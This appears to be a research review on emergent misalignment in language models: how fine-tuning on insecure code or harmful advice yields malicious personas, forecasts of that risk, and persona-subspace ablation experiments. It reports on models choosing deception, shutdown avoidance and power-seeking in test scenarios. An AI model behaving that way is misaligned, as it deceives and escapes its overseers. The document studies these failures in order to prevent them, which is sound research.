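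Nadaf took both the aligned and the misaligned answer to each prompt from one pool, sampled from three models that had already been misaligned by training on medical, financial or sports advice. If the aligned answers had come from the original model, the margin would also have reflected differences in writing style between the models. The forecast uses no persona direction, but it does depend on earlier misaligned models. None of the three had trained on insecure code, the dataset whose effect Nadaf wanted to predict.

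### The first training step

Nadaf's fine-tuning used Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's change by the recent size of its gradient. On the first step there is no history, so every weight moves by about the same amount, and only the sign of its gradient matters. If L is the loss on the training data, the direction of the first step is

u = −sign(∇L)

The forecast is the inner product of this step with the gradient of the margin:

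R = ∇M · u

R is the rate at which the margin changes as the weights move along u. Suppose a model had three weights, with ∇M = (3, −1, 2) and ∇L = (−0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Then u = (1, −1, −1) and R = 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Because R is positive, a step along u makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Using only the signs of ∇L keeps a dataset from scoring higher merely because the model predicts it less well and its gradients are therefore larger.

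The most informative comparison is between insecure code and the educational version, because the assistant's replies are the same in both. Nadaf grouped the prompts into 75 clusters and found that R was higher for insecure code in 69% of them. The average difference was statistically clear but only about 7% of the level the two datasets shared, and R correlated at 0.99 between the datasets across clusters. If we drew one cluster at random for each dataset, insecure code would have the higher R only about 54% of the time.

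Other datasets make the result harder to interpret. Nadaf used cosines to compare them on a common scale:

| Source of the step or weight change | Average cosine with the margin's gradient |
|---|---|
| Random signs | 0.000003 |
| Complete fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice | 0.0028 to 0.0037 |
| First step on educational code | 0.0179 |
| First step on secure code | 0.0184 |
| First step on insecure code | 0.0194 |
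| First step on harmless chat | 0.0235 |
| First step on insecure code with replies matched to the wrong requests | 0.0317 |

These are averages over individual prompts, so the values for insecure code and harmless chat differ slightly from the cluster averages given earlier.

A developer who ranked datasets by this measure would judge ordinary chat riskier than insecure code. Nadaf does not know why every kind of real text pushes the margin towards misalignment. The complete weight changes that made models misaligned have much lower cosines than a first step on harmless chat. The comparison is inexact because the weight changes and the first step come from different data, but a model can evidently become misaligned without its weights moving far along this gradient.

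### How well the first step predicts later changes

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model three times on each dataset and measured the margin at six points, from step 20 to step 375. Across the 75 clusters, R correlated with the actual change in the margin at 0.79 to 0.80 for insecure code and 0.77 to 0.78 for educational code. A correlation of 0.78 means R explains about 61% of the variation between clusters. The rank correlations were lower, between 0.62 and 0.67, so a few clusters with large values may account for some of the fit.

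The relationship had fully formed by step 20. By then the average margin for insecure code had risen by 37.4 nats, compared with 39.5 by step 375. Which prompts would move, and roughly how far, therefore depended mostly on the model's state before training.

But the forecast distinguishes prompts much better than it distinguishes datasets. R calculated for one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other nearly as well. The average margin rose by 35.0 nats with educational code, 89% as much as with insecure code. R can also be used to estimate the gap between the datasets. The average difference in R was 1.3 million nats per unit step, and each unit of R corresponded to about 1.6 millionths of a nat of actual change, so the estimated gap was 2.1 nats, compared with an actual gap of 4.5. For this single pair of datasets, the estimate from the first step had the right direction and about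 half the actual size.

The models' written answers did not follow even that small difference. Judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on educational code. Although R had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with the margin, these runs do not support using it to predict which dataset would cause more misaligned answers.

The same objection would apply to a persona forecast that reached a similar correlation across prompts. The forecast would have to predict better than R, or account for the difference between insecure and educational code, to show that the persona direction mattered.

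### Predicting which questions go wrong

Activations on the test questions can also predict where a fine-tuned model will misbehave. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models with LoRA and had a judge score the models' answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). They used 320 questions about harmful subjects and 1,414 general questions of the kind users ask, and sampled 50 or 100 answers to each.

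Before this fine-tuning, they gave the model each question without an answer and recorded the activation in its last layer. They projected this activation onto 150 randomly chosen vectors and squared the results. They then fitted a lasso regression to predict the question's average score after fine-tuning from these 150 numbers. Lasso is a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many coefficients to zero, which reduces overfitting.

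The researchers fitted the regression on some questions and tested it on others. They measured its accuracy by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain:

| Fine-tuning data and test questions | R² from the pretrained model | R² from the instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, general questions | 0.41 to 0.44 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Risky financial advice, harmful subjects | 0.46 to 0.48 | 0.49 to 0.52 |
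| Insecure code, harmful subjects | 0.27 to 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.38 |

The ranges cover two choices of activation, either at the last token of the question or averaged over all its tokens. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions, R² fell to slightly below zero, so the predictions were not due to chance. The errors were still large. For financial advice and general questions, the best instruct-model regression had a typical error of 19.7 points, compared with 26.5 for a forecast that gave every question the average score.

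These results concern differences between questions within one fine-tuned model. Suppose a second dataset lowered the score of every question by a further 20 points. A regression fitted to the new scores would have the same R², although the second dataset did much more damage. R² therefore does not measure whether a dataset causes a shift or how large the average shift is. The regression is also fitted to scores collected after fine-tuning, so it can predict scores for new questions but not the effect of a new dataset.

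Some questions may simply be riskier than others for any model. Zhang and colleagues could check this by running the same regression on a model fine-tuned on harmless data, or by first predicting the scores from the original model's scores.

A predictor that uses random vectors may also contain persona information. An activation can include the model's representation of the character who would answer, and 150 random projections may preserve some of it. A direct test would add the projection onto a persona vector as a 151st input. If the errors on new questions did not fall, the persona vector would contain nothing useful that the random projections had missed.

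The same study provides evidence about unmasking because it compares a fine-tuned model with a pretrained one, which has not yet learned to behave as a safe assistant. If fine-tuning merely uncovered the pretrained model's behaviour, both models should do badly on the same questions. But their average scores on each question had a correlation of only about 0.3, so one model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the other's. On one version of a question about making a quick buck, a Qwen coding model averaged 73.7 after training on insecure code, compared with 95.7 for the pretrained model. On a question from a user who had had enough of her husband, the fine-tuned model scored 93.7 and the pretrained model 67.9.

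This is evidence against a simple return to the pretrained state. However, Zhang and colleagues had to rewrite the questions in a "Question, Answer" format for the pretrained model, which could have lowered the correlation.

They also found that test questions whose activations overlapped more with the main directions of variation among the training prompts tended to shift more like those prompts during fine-tuning. In a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' shifts could reproduce a test question's shift, while overlap with random directions explained about 3%. The result fits Li and colleagues' finding that misalignment is stronger on prompts near the training data, though this result is about how activations move, not how harmful the answers become.

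Training loss was a better predictor of overall misalignment. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, lower loss correlated with more harmful answers (0.75 on questions about harmful subjects). No schedule gave a much safer model at the same or lower loss, and on the larger question sets the biggest exceptions were safer by only about 1.5 to 4 points out of 100. Loss is available only during and after training, but a persona measurement taken at the same time should predict misalignment better than loss does.

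### Overlap with safety-sensitive weights

Another approach ignores the model's character and asks whether fine-tuning disturbs the weights on which its safe behaviour depends. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose an "overlap score" for this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They ran the original model on 100 safe answers and estimated the Fisher information matrix, F, which describes how strongly small changes to the weights would alter the probabilities of the model's answers. If Δ is the change in the weights, compressed by a random projection to 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, then

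overlap score = Δᵀ F Δ

Suppose a model had two weights, with sensitivities of 100 and 1 in F. A change of (1, 0.1) would score 100 × 1² + 1 × 0.1² = 100.01, while a change of (0.1, 1) would score 100 × 0.1² + 1 × 1² = 2. The two changes have the same length, but the first scores higher because it falls mostly on the more sensitive weight.

Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance and write that it needs only the dataset and a precomputed F. But the score also depends on Δ, which is not available before fine-tuning, and in their experiments they took Δ from models that had finished training. A developer could therefore use the score before running any safety test, but only after training the model.

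A developer could try to replace Δ with the first training step, but the researchers' own theory suggests that this would often fail because later steps can change direction. They consider a case in which the first step is almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, and prove that under certain conditions the curvature of the training loss bends later steps towards them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of safety at least as fast as the fourth power. Doubling the training time early in a run would therefore multiply the lower bound on the loss of safety by 16.

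To test the score, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, then gave the models 520 harmful requests and had a judge rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice had overlap scores similar to those of an openly harmful dataset, while ordinary datasets had much lower scores. A set of 100 ordinary instructions chosen for their resemblance to harmful training data raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, but its overlap score was not clearly higher than those of the harmless datasets.

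Full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness rating from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.78 it reached after fine-tuning on financial advice. The researchers report that the harmless datasets in general had low overlap scores. If the mathematics data did too, the score reflected the type of dataset better than the harm it caused. With LoRA, the relationship between overlap and harmfulness was unclear. The researchers suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes a matrix computed from the original model less reliable.

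The score is also the same for Δ and −Δ, so a change that strengthened refusals could score as high as one that weakened them. The test measures compliance with harmful requests, so a successful forecast would support the view that fine-tuning damages safeguards, but it would not show that a malicious persona caused the compliance.

### Forecasts from the text of the dataset

The most successful of these forecasts that can be made before training comes from reading the data. In the benchmark by Chen, Lee and colleagues, a language model reads 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and reports any patterns that might corrupt a model. A reader then scores how coherently the data push towards each kind of failure. A logistic regression combines this score with the dataset's highest score for any failure, how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs, and how often the target model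 already showed it.

This method reached an AUC of 0.801. Current language models that received a preview of the data and were simply asked for a probability reached 0.48 to 0.65. When the researchers gave one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, the four numbers from their method, its AUC rose to 0.785. Much of the advantage therefore came from the careful reading and the record of earlier runs. The highest score for any failure was especially useful, correlating at 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared after training.

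Three of the four inputs contain no information about the target model, and the fourth, its starting rate, is only a weak signal. The accuracy of these forecasts therefore comes mostly from the data and the history of other models. A persona forecast of similar accuracy could be accurate for the same reason.

### Comparisons on the same training runs

The closest direct comparison is of methods for identifying which examples in a dataset cause harmful changes in the model. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) built four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained misaligned opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in school mathematics. They scored every example with several methods, removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how evil or sycophantic it became.

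One method, the influence function, uses no persona direction. It estimates how giving a training example z more weight would change a behaviour φ:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H is a matrix that corrects for the curvature of the loss. Without H, the formula is an inner product of two gradients, much as Nadaf's R is. Kowal and colleagues compared the formula with the projection difference and the plain projection of each answer, both of which use a persona vector. They also tested a hybrid, Concept Influence, which keeps the gradients but uses the projection onto the persona vector as the behaviour φ. They show that the projection difference roughly approximates this hybrid.

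For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, the hybrid did best on all four datasets. The two simpler persona measures beat the influence function on medical advice and opinions, which resemble the test questions. They were much less reliable on mathematical mistakes, where the plain projection sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, the influence function did worse for both traits than the methods that used a persona vector.

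These results favour the persona vector more than they first appear to, because the influence function used answers from the fine-tuned model and so had information about the outcome. The two simpler persona measures needed only the original model and were also faster. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds with the plain projection and 142 seconds with the projection difference, compared with 1,161 seconds with the influence function.

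The four methods do not include a random direction or a language model that reads the examples. Half the examples in each dataset were deliberately bad, so a careful reader might have done as well. Ranking examples within a dataset also differs from predicting how much the whole dataset will change a model.

Wang, Xu and colleagues forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe answers after fine-tuning by adding a dataset's average activation to the model. They tested secure code, insecure code and two sets of harmless instructions. Their forecasts missed the actual rates by an average of 4.0 percentage points, only slightly better than the 4.2 points from assuming no change from the original rate of 40.75%. They also forecast higher rates for both instruction datasets than for both code datasets, but the actual rates were higher for code.

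In Nghiem and colleagues' monitoring experiment, trait directions did better than several generic measurements. But the experiment required a partly trained model, so it does not show whether the directions would help before training starts.

None of these studies compares a persona projection with both a gradient forecast and a reading of the data on the same new datasets. Nadaf reports no forecast from persona projections for the insecure and educational runs, and Zhang and colleagues do not include a persona vector in their regression. Springer and colleagues discuss OpenAI's persona features but do not test them against the overlap score.

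Nadaf's runs would be a good place to start because the persona subspace already exists, as do the values of R for the same model and prompts. Researchers could calculate how far the insecure and educational examples extend along the subspace before training, then test whether this predicts the 4.5-nat gap between them better than R does. With only two datasets, a correct prediction could easily be luck, so they would need to repeat the test on many pairs of harmful and harmless datasets and predict the rate of misaligned answers as well as the margin.

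## Where persona directions come from and whether they amount to dispositions

An instruct model has already gone through several stages of training before a developer fine-tunes it. Pretraining teaches it to predict text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example conversations, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers. Researchers who looked for persona directions at these stages found that some form very early in pretraining, so fine-tuning on bad advice doesn't have to create them. Showing whether the model is inclined to act on them requires different evidence.

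### Persona vectors early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the earliest point in training at which a persona vector works. They used 17 checkpoints, which are copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion tokens into training. From each checkpoint they tried to compute vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), then used those vectors to steer the same checkpoint.

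The first usable vectors appeared after about 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. At earlier checkpoints the model's text was incoherent or did not show the traits, so the researchers had no examples to average. The model may have represented the traits before the researchers could extract vectors for them. Steering with the evil vector had roughly its full effect almost at once, whereas the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest this is because malice is common online and easy to imitate, while humour takes more skill with language.

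The early vectors were rough versions of the later ones. The earliest had a cosine of about 0.3 with the vector from the end of pretraining, and the cosine rose steadily during training. If researchers steer with an early vector half as long as a typical activation, its component along the final direction is only 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of the activation's length. Either this small push is enough to steer the model, or the early vector also works through other directions. The second explanation is plausible because the evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories all worked despite having low cosines with one another.

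The model's responses when told to show a trait also changed during pretraining. Sadism (harm done for pleasure) became more common in the evil examples early in pretraining. In the sycophantic examples, the model became more likely to address a problematic view directly. An "evil" vector extracted at 13 billion tokens therefore represents a slightly different trait from one extracted at 6 trillion.

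The early vectors could nevertheless steer the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, although later ones generally had larger effects. The results were less consistent for a second model, Apertus-8B. Its first available checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining, already yields persona vectors, but evil vectors extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the instruct version. A direction that forms early therefore may not steer the finished model, and the exception here is evil, the trait most relevant to emergent misalignment.

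### Why steering does not reveal a tendency

Moskvoretskii and colleagues define a persona as a behavioural disposition, but steering measures only how a model behaves when a vector is added. Without steering, the fully pretrained OLMo-3 model scored between 1.3 and 1.9 out of 100 for evil, depending on the prompt format. Adding the evil vector derived from character descriptions raised the score by 6.7 to 21.5 points. The model's later layers can evidently turn this direction into malicious text, but the model rarely produces such text without the added vector. It may need the direction only to follow text about malicious characters.

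The researchers also recorded how often each checkpoint showed a trait when a description called for it. This rate generally rose during pretraining, but it did not closely track how strongly the vectors steered. Vectors from checkpoints that often failed to act out the description could steer as strongly as vectors from later checkpoints. A model can therefore get better at playing a character on request without its persona vector steering more strongly.

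Later training made some of the vectors less effective for steering. After SFT, only impoliteness became harder to bring out. Evil and sycophancy became harder to bring out after direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preference training method used for OLMo-3. A final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made little further difference.

This makes preference training the most likely source of a mask, if there is one. But the experiments measured only how far steering moves the model, not how often it misbehaves without steering. If the unmasking hypothesis is right, the SFT checkpoint, which has not had preference training, should give some malicious answers without steering. Researchers could test this by sampling many unsteered answers from the SFT and DPO checkpoints. If both almost never gave malicious answers, preference training would have weakened the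 effect of steering without hiding any noticeable tendency to give such answers.

### The persona selection model and the Assistant axis

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, based on the real people and fictional figures in its data. Later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a person using a chatbot is interacting with something like a character in a story that the model is writing. They therefore recommend reasoning about the Assistant's psychology in human terms and adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data.

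On this account, fine-tuning on insecure code could change which character the model takes the Assistant to be. Suppose a model updates by Bayes' rule and initially gives a weight of 0.1% to a reckless Assistant and 99.9% to a careful one. Suppose also that the reckless Assistant is 1.2 times as likely as the careful one to write each insecure reply. Fifty such replies would multiply the odds of the reckless Assistant by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100, and raise its weight to about 90%. If its initial weight were ten times smaller, reaching 90% would take only about 13 more replies.

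The example shows why a very rare character could become dominant after training on 6,000 examples, although real fine-tuning does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. It also shows that the persona selection model doesn't require a strong hidden disposition. The language model can produce the reckless character before fine-tuning, even though the Assistant almost never behaves recklessly. This fits amplification better than unmasking, because training makes an existing character more likely without removing a safeguard.

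In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues computed directions for many character types and found that the main dimension of variation runs from the default assistant to characters unlike it. Steering models away from the assistant end made them more likely to identify as someone or something else. The axis was also present in pretrained models, where it promoted helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Pretraining thus seems to supply material for the helpful character as well as for villains.

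Limiting how far activations could move along the axis reduced the share of harmful responses from 83% to 41% in Qwen3 32B and from 65% to 33% in Llama 3.3 70B, while largely preserving performance in mathematics and general knowledge. Keeping a model close to the Assistant therefore protects against some harmful behaviour, but a model that moves away from it does not necessarily become malicious. For example, when OpenAI researchers suppressed the "assistant persona" feature, the model gave whimsical answers.

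Moskvoretskii and colleagues argue that the early persona vectors support the persona selection model, and conclude that later training mostly adjusts how strongly a persona shows. Their evidence is stronger for individual traits than for whole characters. They tested only four traits, and they describe the Assistant as closer to a particular configuration of traits from pretraining than to a new representation. That configuration could still be new even if every trait in it came from pretraining, which the creation hypothesis allows.

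### Reading and expressing the direction in a base model

If a model learns its characters in pretraining, the base model should already contain the misalignment direction. Drake and Eberstadt found an AUC of about 0.89 in the Qwen2.5-32B base model, which is consistent with this. When they repeated the test with four LoRA runs, the AUC ranged from 0.84 to 0.93, while classifiers with shuffled labels performed at chance.

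The researchers claim only that the direction existed before the model was trained as an assistant. They don't claim that it came from human writing, because modern pretraining data may include text by AI systems that were already aligned.

Steering mostly made the base model's text incoherent, but the model sometimes expressed the persona. In one test, the researchers added a misalignment direction taken from a fine-tuned instruct model, and the base model gave 71 misaligned answers out of 2,000, compared with 18 with a random direction and 11 with no steering. About 72% of its answers under the misalignment direction were coherent. In a later test with recalibrated steering strengths, the base model again gave misaligned answers, while two instruct models resisted.

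The base model can most likely express the persona at a low rate, within a limited range of steering strengths. The two instruct models resisted steering, while Nadaf's steered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave many misaligned answers, so training as an assistant does not consistently make the persona easier to express. These results describe how the models behave under steering and do not indicate that the base model has a hidden preference for misaligned answers.

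### Return to the base model or movement towards a persona

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether fine-tuning misaligns an instruct model by returning it to its state before safety training. As described earlier, all their instruct models moved back towards the base model, but only LoRA training on insecure code moved models towards the misalignment persona. The two directions were almost at right angles to each other, so the second movement was not just part of the first. The results for one run of each type, including those that started from the base model, were:

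| Starting model | Training data | Method | Movement from base towards instruct | Cosine with persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | Insecure code | LoRA | −58.8 | +0.11 |
| Instruct | Secure code | LoRA | −62.2 | 0.00 |
| Instruct | Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | −123.1 | −0.10 |
| Instruct | Secure code | Full fine-tuning | −117.2 | −0.05 |
| Base | Insecure code | LoRA | +13.0 | +0.15 |
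| Base | Secure code | LoRA | +6.6 | −0.01 |
| Base | Insecure code | Full fine-tuning | −38.3 | −0.07 |
| Base | Secure code | Full fine-tuning | −17.4 | 0.00 |

Full fine-tuning moved the instruct models about twice as far back towards their base models as LoRA did, in absolute terms, but did not make them broadly misaligned. Such a shift is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment in these models.

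The base model trained with LoRA on insecure code became slightly misaligned while moving *towards* the instruct model, the opposite of what a simple erosion account predicts. Its only obvious similarity to the misaligned instruct model is that both moved along the persona direction.

That similarity is partly a result of the method, because the persona direction came from models misaligned by LoRA training on insecure code. The other rows are more informative because the direction did not come from the models in them. LoRA training on secure code left the persona projection near zero, and five training runs gave the same pattern. Full fine-tuning moved instruct models away from the persona whether the code was secure or insecure, so this movement seems to depend on the training method rather than on how harmful the data is.

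For the misaligned instruct model, the drift's cosine with the base-to-instruct direction was −0.75, so movement back towards the base model accounts for about 56% of the drift's squared length. Movement along the persona direction accounts for only about 1%. It tracks misalignment better than movement towards the base model does, but most of the change in the model's activations from fine-tuning had little to do with the persona.

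Some of the large component may have nothing to do with safety either. Drake and Eberstadt trained all their models on plain text without the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat. This text resembles pretraining data more than a chat does, so the format alone could have moved the instruct models towards the base model. Repeating the measurement with chat-formatted training data would show how much of that shift comes from the format.

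### Tracing persona features to web documents

A direction that forms in pretraining presumably reflects something in the pretraining data. Vetter and colleagues tried to find the source of 23 SAE features that caused misalignment when used for steering. The developers of their four models have not released the pretraining data, so the researchers sampled one million web documents from an open collection, spread evenly over 24 topics. They ranked the documents by each feature's average activation and examined the top 1,000.

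Features for villains and domination were most active on descriptions of fictional characters, dark role-play and accounts of coercion or abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking documents on many subjects, often blogs and opinion pieces. The text that activates a misalignment feature is therefore not always openly harmful. The method only finds text that activates the features now, and the models may never have trained on those particular pages, so it cannot show that these documents formed the features.

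To check the ranking, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the top-ranked documents for one feature. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. But the fine-tuned models often produced text resembling web pages instead of answering questions, so a persona feature can become more active without giving the model a coherent disposition to misbehave.

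Vetter and colleagues then tried to turn the documents into better training data for three of the features. They selected 1,000 documents per feature, had a language model write a matching user request for each document, and had GPT-4o-mini remove web artefacts while keeping the human author's content and tone. Fine-tuning on these pairs still did not reliably misalign the models. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, in Gemma 3, where 32.08% of answers were incoherent.

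The result was different when GPT-4o-mini used each document only as a starting point for a new request and answer. Gemma 3 then gave 10.42% misaligned answers and 9.58% incoherent ones. Gemma 2 gave 10.83% misaligned answers after training on pairs based on documents for a Gemma 3 feature, so the data did not have to match a feature in the model being trained.

Both the documents' subject matter and the synthetic format in which GPT-4o-mini presented it seem to contribute to the effect. Gemma 3 still gave misaligned answers 3.96% of the time when the synthetic data came from random documents and the training settings were the same. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.32 times as high with the selected documents as with random ones.

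The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a persona from pretraining to the assistant role without creating the persona. Synthetic answers would do this efficiently because they present the harmful content as something the assistant says. If the researchers are right, fine-tuning would still create the assistant's disposition to act like that persona.

The experiment does not separate the effect of the answer format from that of GPT-4o-mini's writing style. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that people wrote in the role of an assistant would help separate the two. If those answers misaligned the models as strongly as the synthetic data did, the connection to the assistant role would be the more likely explanation.

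### Changing the pretraining data

Researchers can test the influence of pretraining more directly by changing the data and training new models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the material about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web data, and another on web data with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

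The researchers told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios about matters such as deception, avoiding shutdown and gaining power. It had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. Some scenarios matched the synthetic documents and others did not:

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matching scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
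| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This test comes closer to measuring a disposition than steering does, because it records what the model chooses in the assistant's role with no vector added. But guessing would give 50%, so the figures of 45% and 51% may reflect weak preferences in small models rather than a tendency towards malice. The low rates are stronger evidence of a disposition, since guessing cannot explain them. Pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI apparently gave the model a preference for aligned actions that extended to scenarios it had not seen.

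This preference persisted after training as an assistant. After the same SFT and preference training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the positive documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary data, so a worse tendency before assistant training did not necessarily lead to a worse assistant.

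The tendencies could also change late in training. Tice and colleagues added positive documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, and the assistant chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were included throughout. In OLMo-3, a usable evil vector formed in the first 0.22% of pretraining. These results come from different models and traits, but together they suggest that a representation can form early while the tendency to use it remains easy to change.

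Tice and colleagues gave models a better starting tendency by pretraining them on positive documents, but report that this did not reduce emergent misalignment from later narrow fine-tuning. If fine-tuning mainly released an existing tendency, models with less of it should have been harder to misalign. Similarly, in the *Alignment Forecasting* benchmark, a model's starting rate of bad behaviour did not help predict whether it would get worse.

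This is moderate evidence against unmasking. The scenarios test whether an AI seeks power or deceives its overseers, but emergent misalignment also includes dangerous advice and hateful opinions. The positive documents may therefore have changed a different tendency from the one that fine-tuning brings out. Tice and colleagues consider the question largely outside the scope of their work and trained only one model of each type. A stronger test would measure misaligned answers to the same open-ended questions before and after narrow fine-tuning, in several models that differ only in their pretraining data.

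### Traits that models express, suppress and resist

Auditing many traits in one model can show which persona directions correspond to its ordinary behaviour. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) examined 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The traits covered general personality, and the model's behaviour as a clinician, a primary-school teacher and an agent carrying out tasks. For each trait, they scored the model's ordinary answers from 0 to 100, then measured how much the score rose under the strongest steering they tried.

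They call a trait "natural" if it scores at least 70 without steering and rises by at most 10 points. A "steerable" trait starts below 70 and rises by at least 10. An "intractable" trait starts below 70 and hardly rises, or the model will not produce the examples needed to compute a vector. The counts were:

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
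| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5, plus evil |

All nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness and adaptability, were natural in both models. Among the 17 clinician traits, the natural ones closely matched those a psychologist judged desirable. Steering produced the largest gains in traits the models usually avoid, such as exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy.

Only the "natural" label directly describes a disposition. A "steerable" trait is one the model can show under steering, which may or may not reflect a suppressed tendency. A trait that scores 65 without steering and one that scores 2 could both be labeled steerable, so the unsteered score contains information for forecasting that the label leaves out.

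The "intractable" label can also reflect a limitation of the method. Zeng and colleagues could not compute an evil vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, but a vector from a fine-tuned version did make it behave badly. A model's refusal to demonstrate a trait is not evidence that it lacks a representation of it.

The audit did not include random vectors, so some of the gains may come from the general disturbance that steering causes. In addition, gpt-oss-20b scored the answers, including its own. Its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's for three traits in a separate model, which reduces the concern about self-scoring but does not remove it.

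Zeng and colleagues leave open whether their classification still holds after fine-tuning. Researchers could classify a model's traits, record a prediction for each, and then fine-tune copies of the model on several narrow datasets. If steerable traits changed more than intractable ones, the model's ability to express a trait under steering would help predict how much that trait changes. If scores before fine-tuning predicted the change even among traits that respond equally to steering, existing dispositions would matter too.

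## Experiments that remove or add a persona direction

A forecast based on a persona direction could be accurate even if fine-tuning doesn't depend on that direction to change the model. To test for dependence, researchers remove the direction while a model trains and check whether the model still becomes misaligned. They also add the direction to a model that has had no harmful training. Both tests are more convincing if researchers choose the direction before seeing any outcome, as Nadaf did with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

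### A subspace fixed in advance

Nadaf had the model answer 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code). Nadaf then showed the model the same answers, presented once as the work of a reckless writer and once as the work of a careful one, and measured how its activations differed. For each domain, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences, giving a four-dimensional subspace.

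Two such subspaces have four angles between them, and the average squared cosine of these angles measures how much the subspaces overlap:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for subspaces at right angles. For two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space, it averages 4/5,120, or about 0.00078. The six pairs of domains averaged 0.513, 657 times as high.

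This ratio is less impressive than it sounds, because almost any consistent contrast between prompts would probably beat random subspaces by a wide margin. When Nadaf contrasted writing styles, such as formal and casual, instead of reckless and careful writers, the overlap between domains was 0.801, more than 1,000 times the random level. Contrasting topics gave an overlap of 0.455.

A more informative question is whether the persona subspace is just a style subspace. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each contrast and found an overlap of 0.182 between persona and style, below the preset limit of 0.30. The model's representation of a reckless writer therefore includes some differences in style but is mostly distinct from it.

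### Removing the subspace during training

For the interventions, Nadaf built a four-dimensional persona subspace separately at layers 18, 24 and 30 and saved all three before fine-tuning any model. If the columns of U are the four directions at one layer, projecting them out changes the activation to

h → h − UUᵀh

Nadaf applied this projection throughout LoRA training on risky financial advice. The projection also blocks the gradient along the four directions, so training doesn't push earlier layers to move the activations along them. After training, Nadaf tested the model without the projection.

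After ordinary training, 27.7% of answers were misaligned. Removing the persona subspace during training reduced this to 0 of 2,100 answers and raised average coherence from 85.9 to 96.3, so garbled text does not explain the drop. When a random four-dimensional subspace was removed instead, the rate was 27.5%.

The result also held under several changes to the experiment. A second pass through the data left the rate at 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training of the same length. With advice on extreme sports as the training data, the rate fell from 25.9% to zero. The rate was still zero when Nadaf took out the part that the persona directions shared with the Assistant direction before removing them. Without that step, removing them might have worked by disturbing the assistant character, because their average cosine with the Assistant direction was 0.565.

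The random control has two weaknesses. A random four-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 0.08% of an activation's squared length, whereas the persona subspace contains much more, and removing any subspace that the model uses heavily might interfere with training. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that contains as much of the activation as the persona subspace does. Nadaf also drew only one random subspace, so the three training runs with it do not measure how much the result varies between random subspaces.

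Removing the persona subspace also eliminated the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach. After ordinary training, the model gave the intended bad financial advice 90.2% of the time. With the subspace removed, it did so 0.0% of the time, although Nadaf had aimed for a drop of no more than 5 percentage points. If the model never learned to give bad financial advice, it had nothing to generalise to other subjects.

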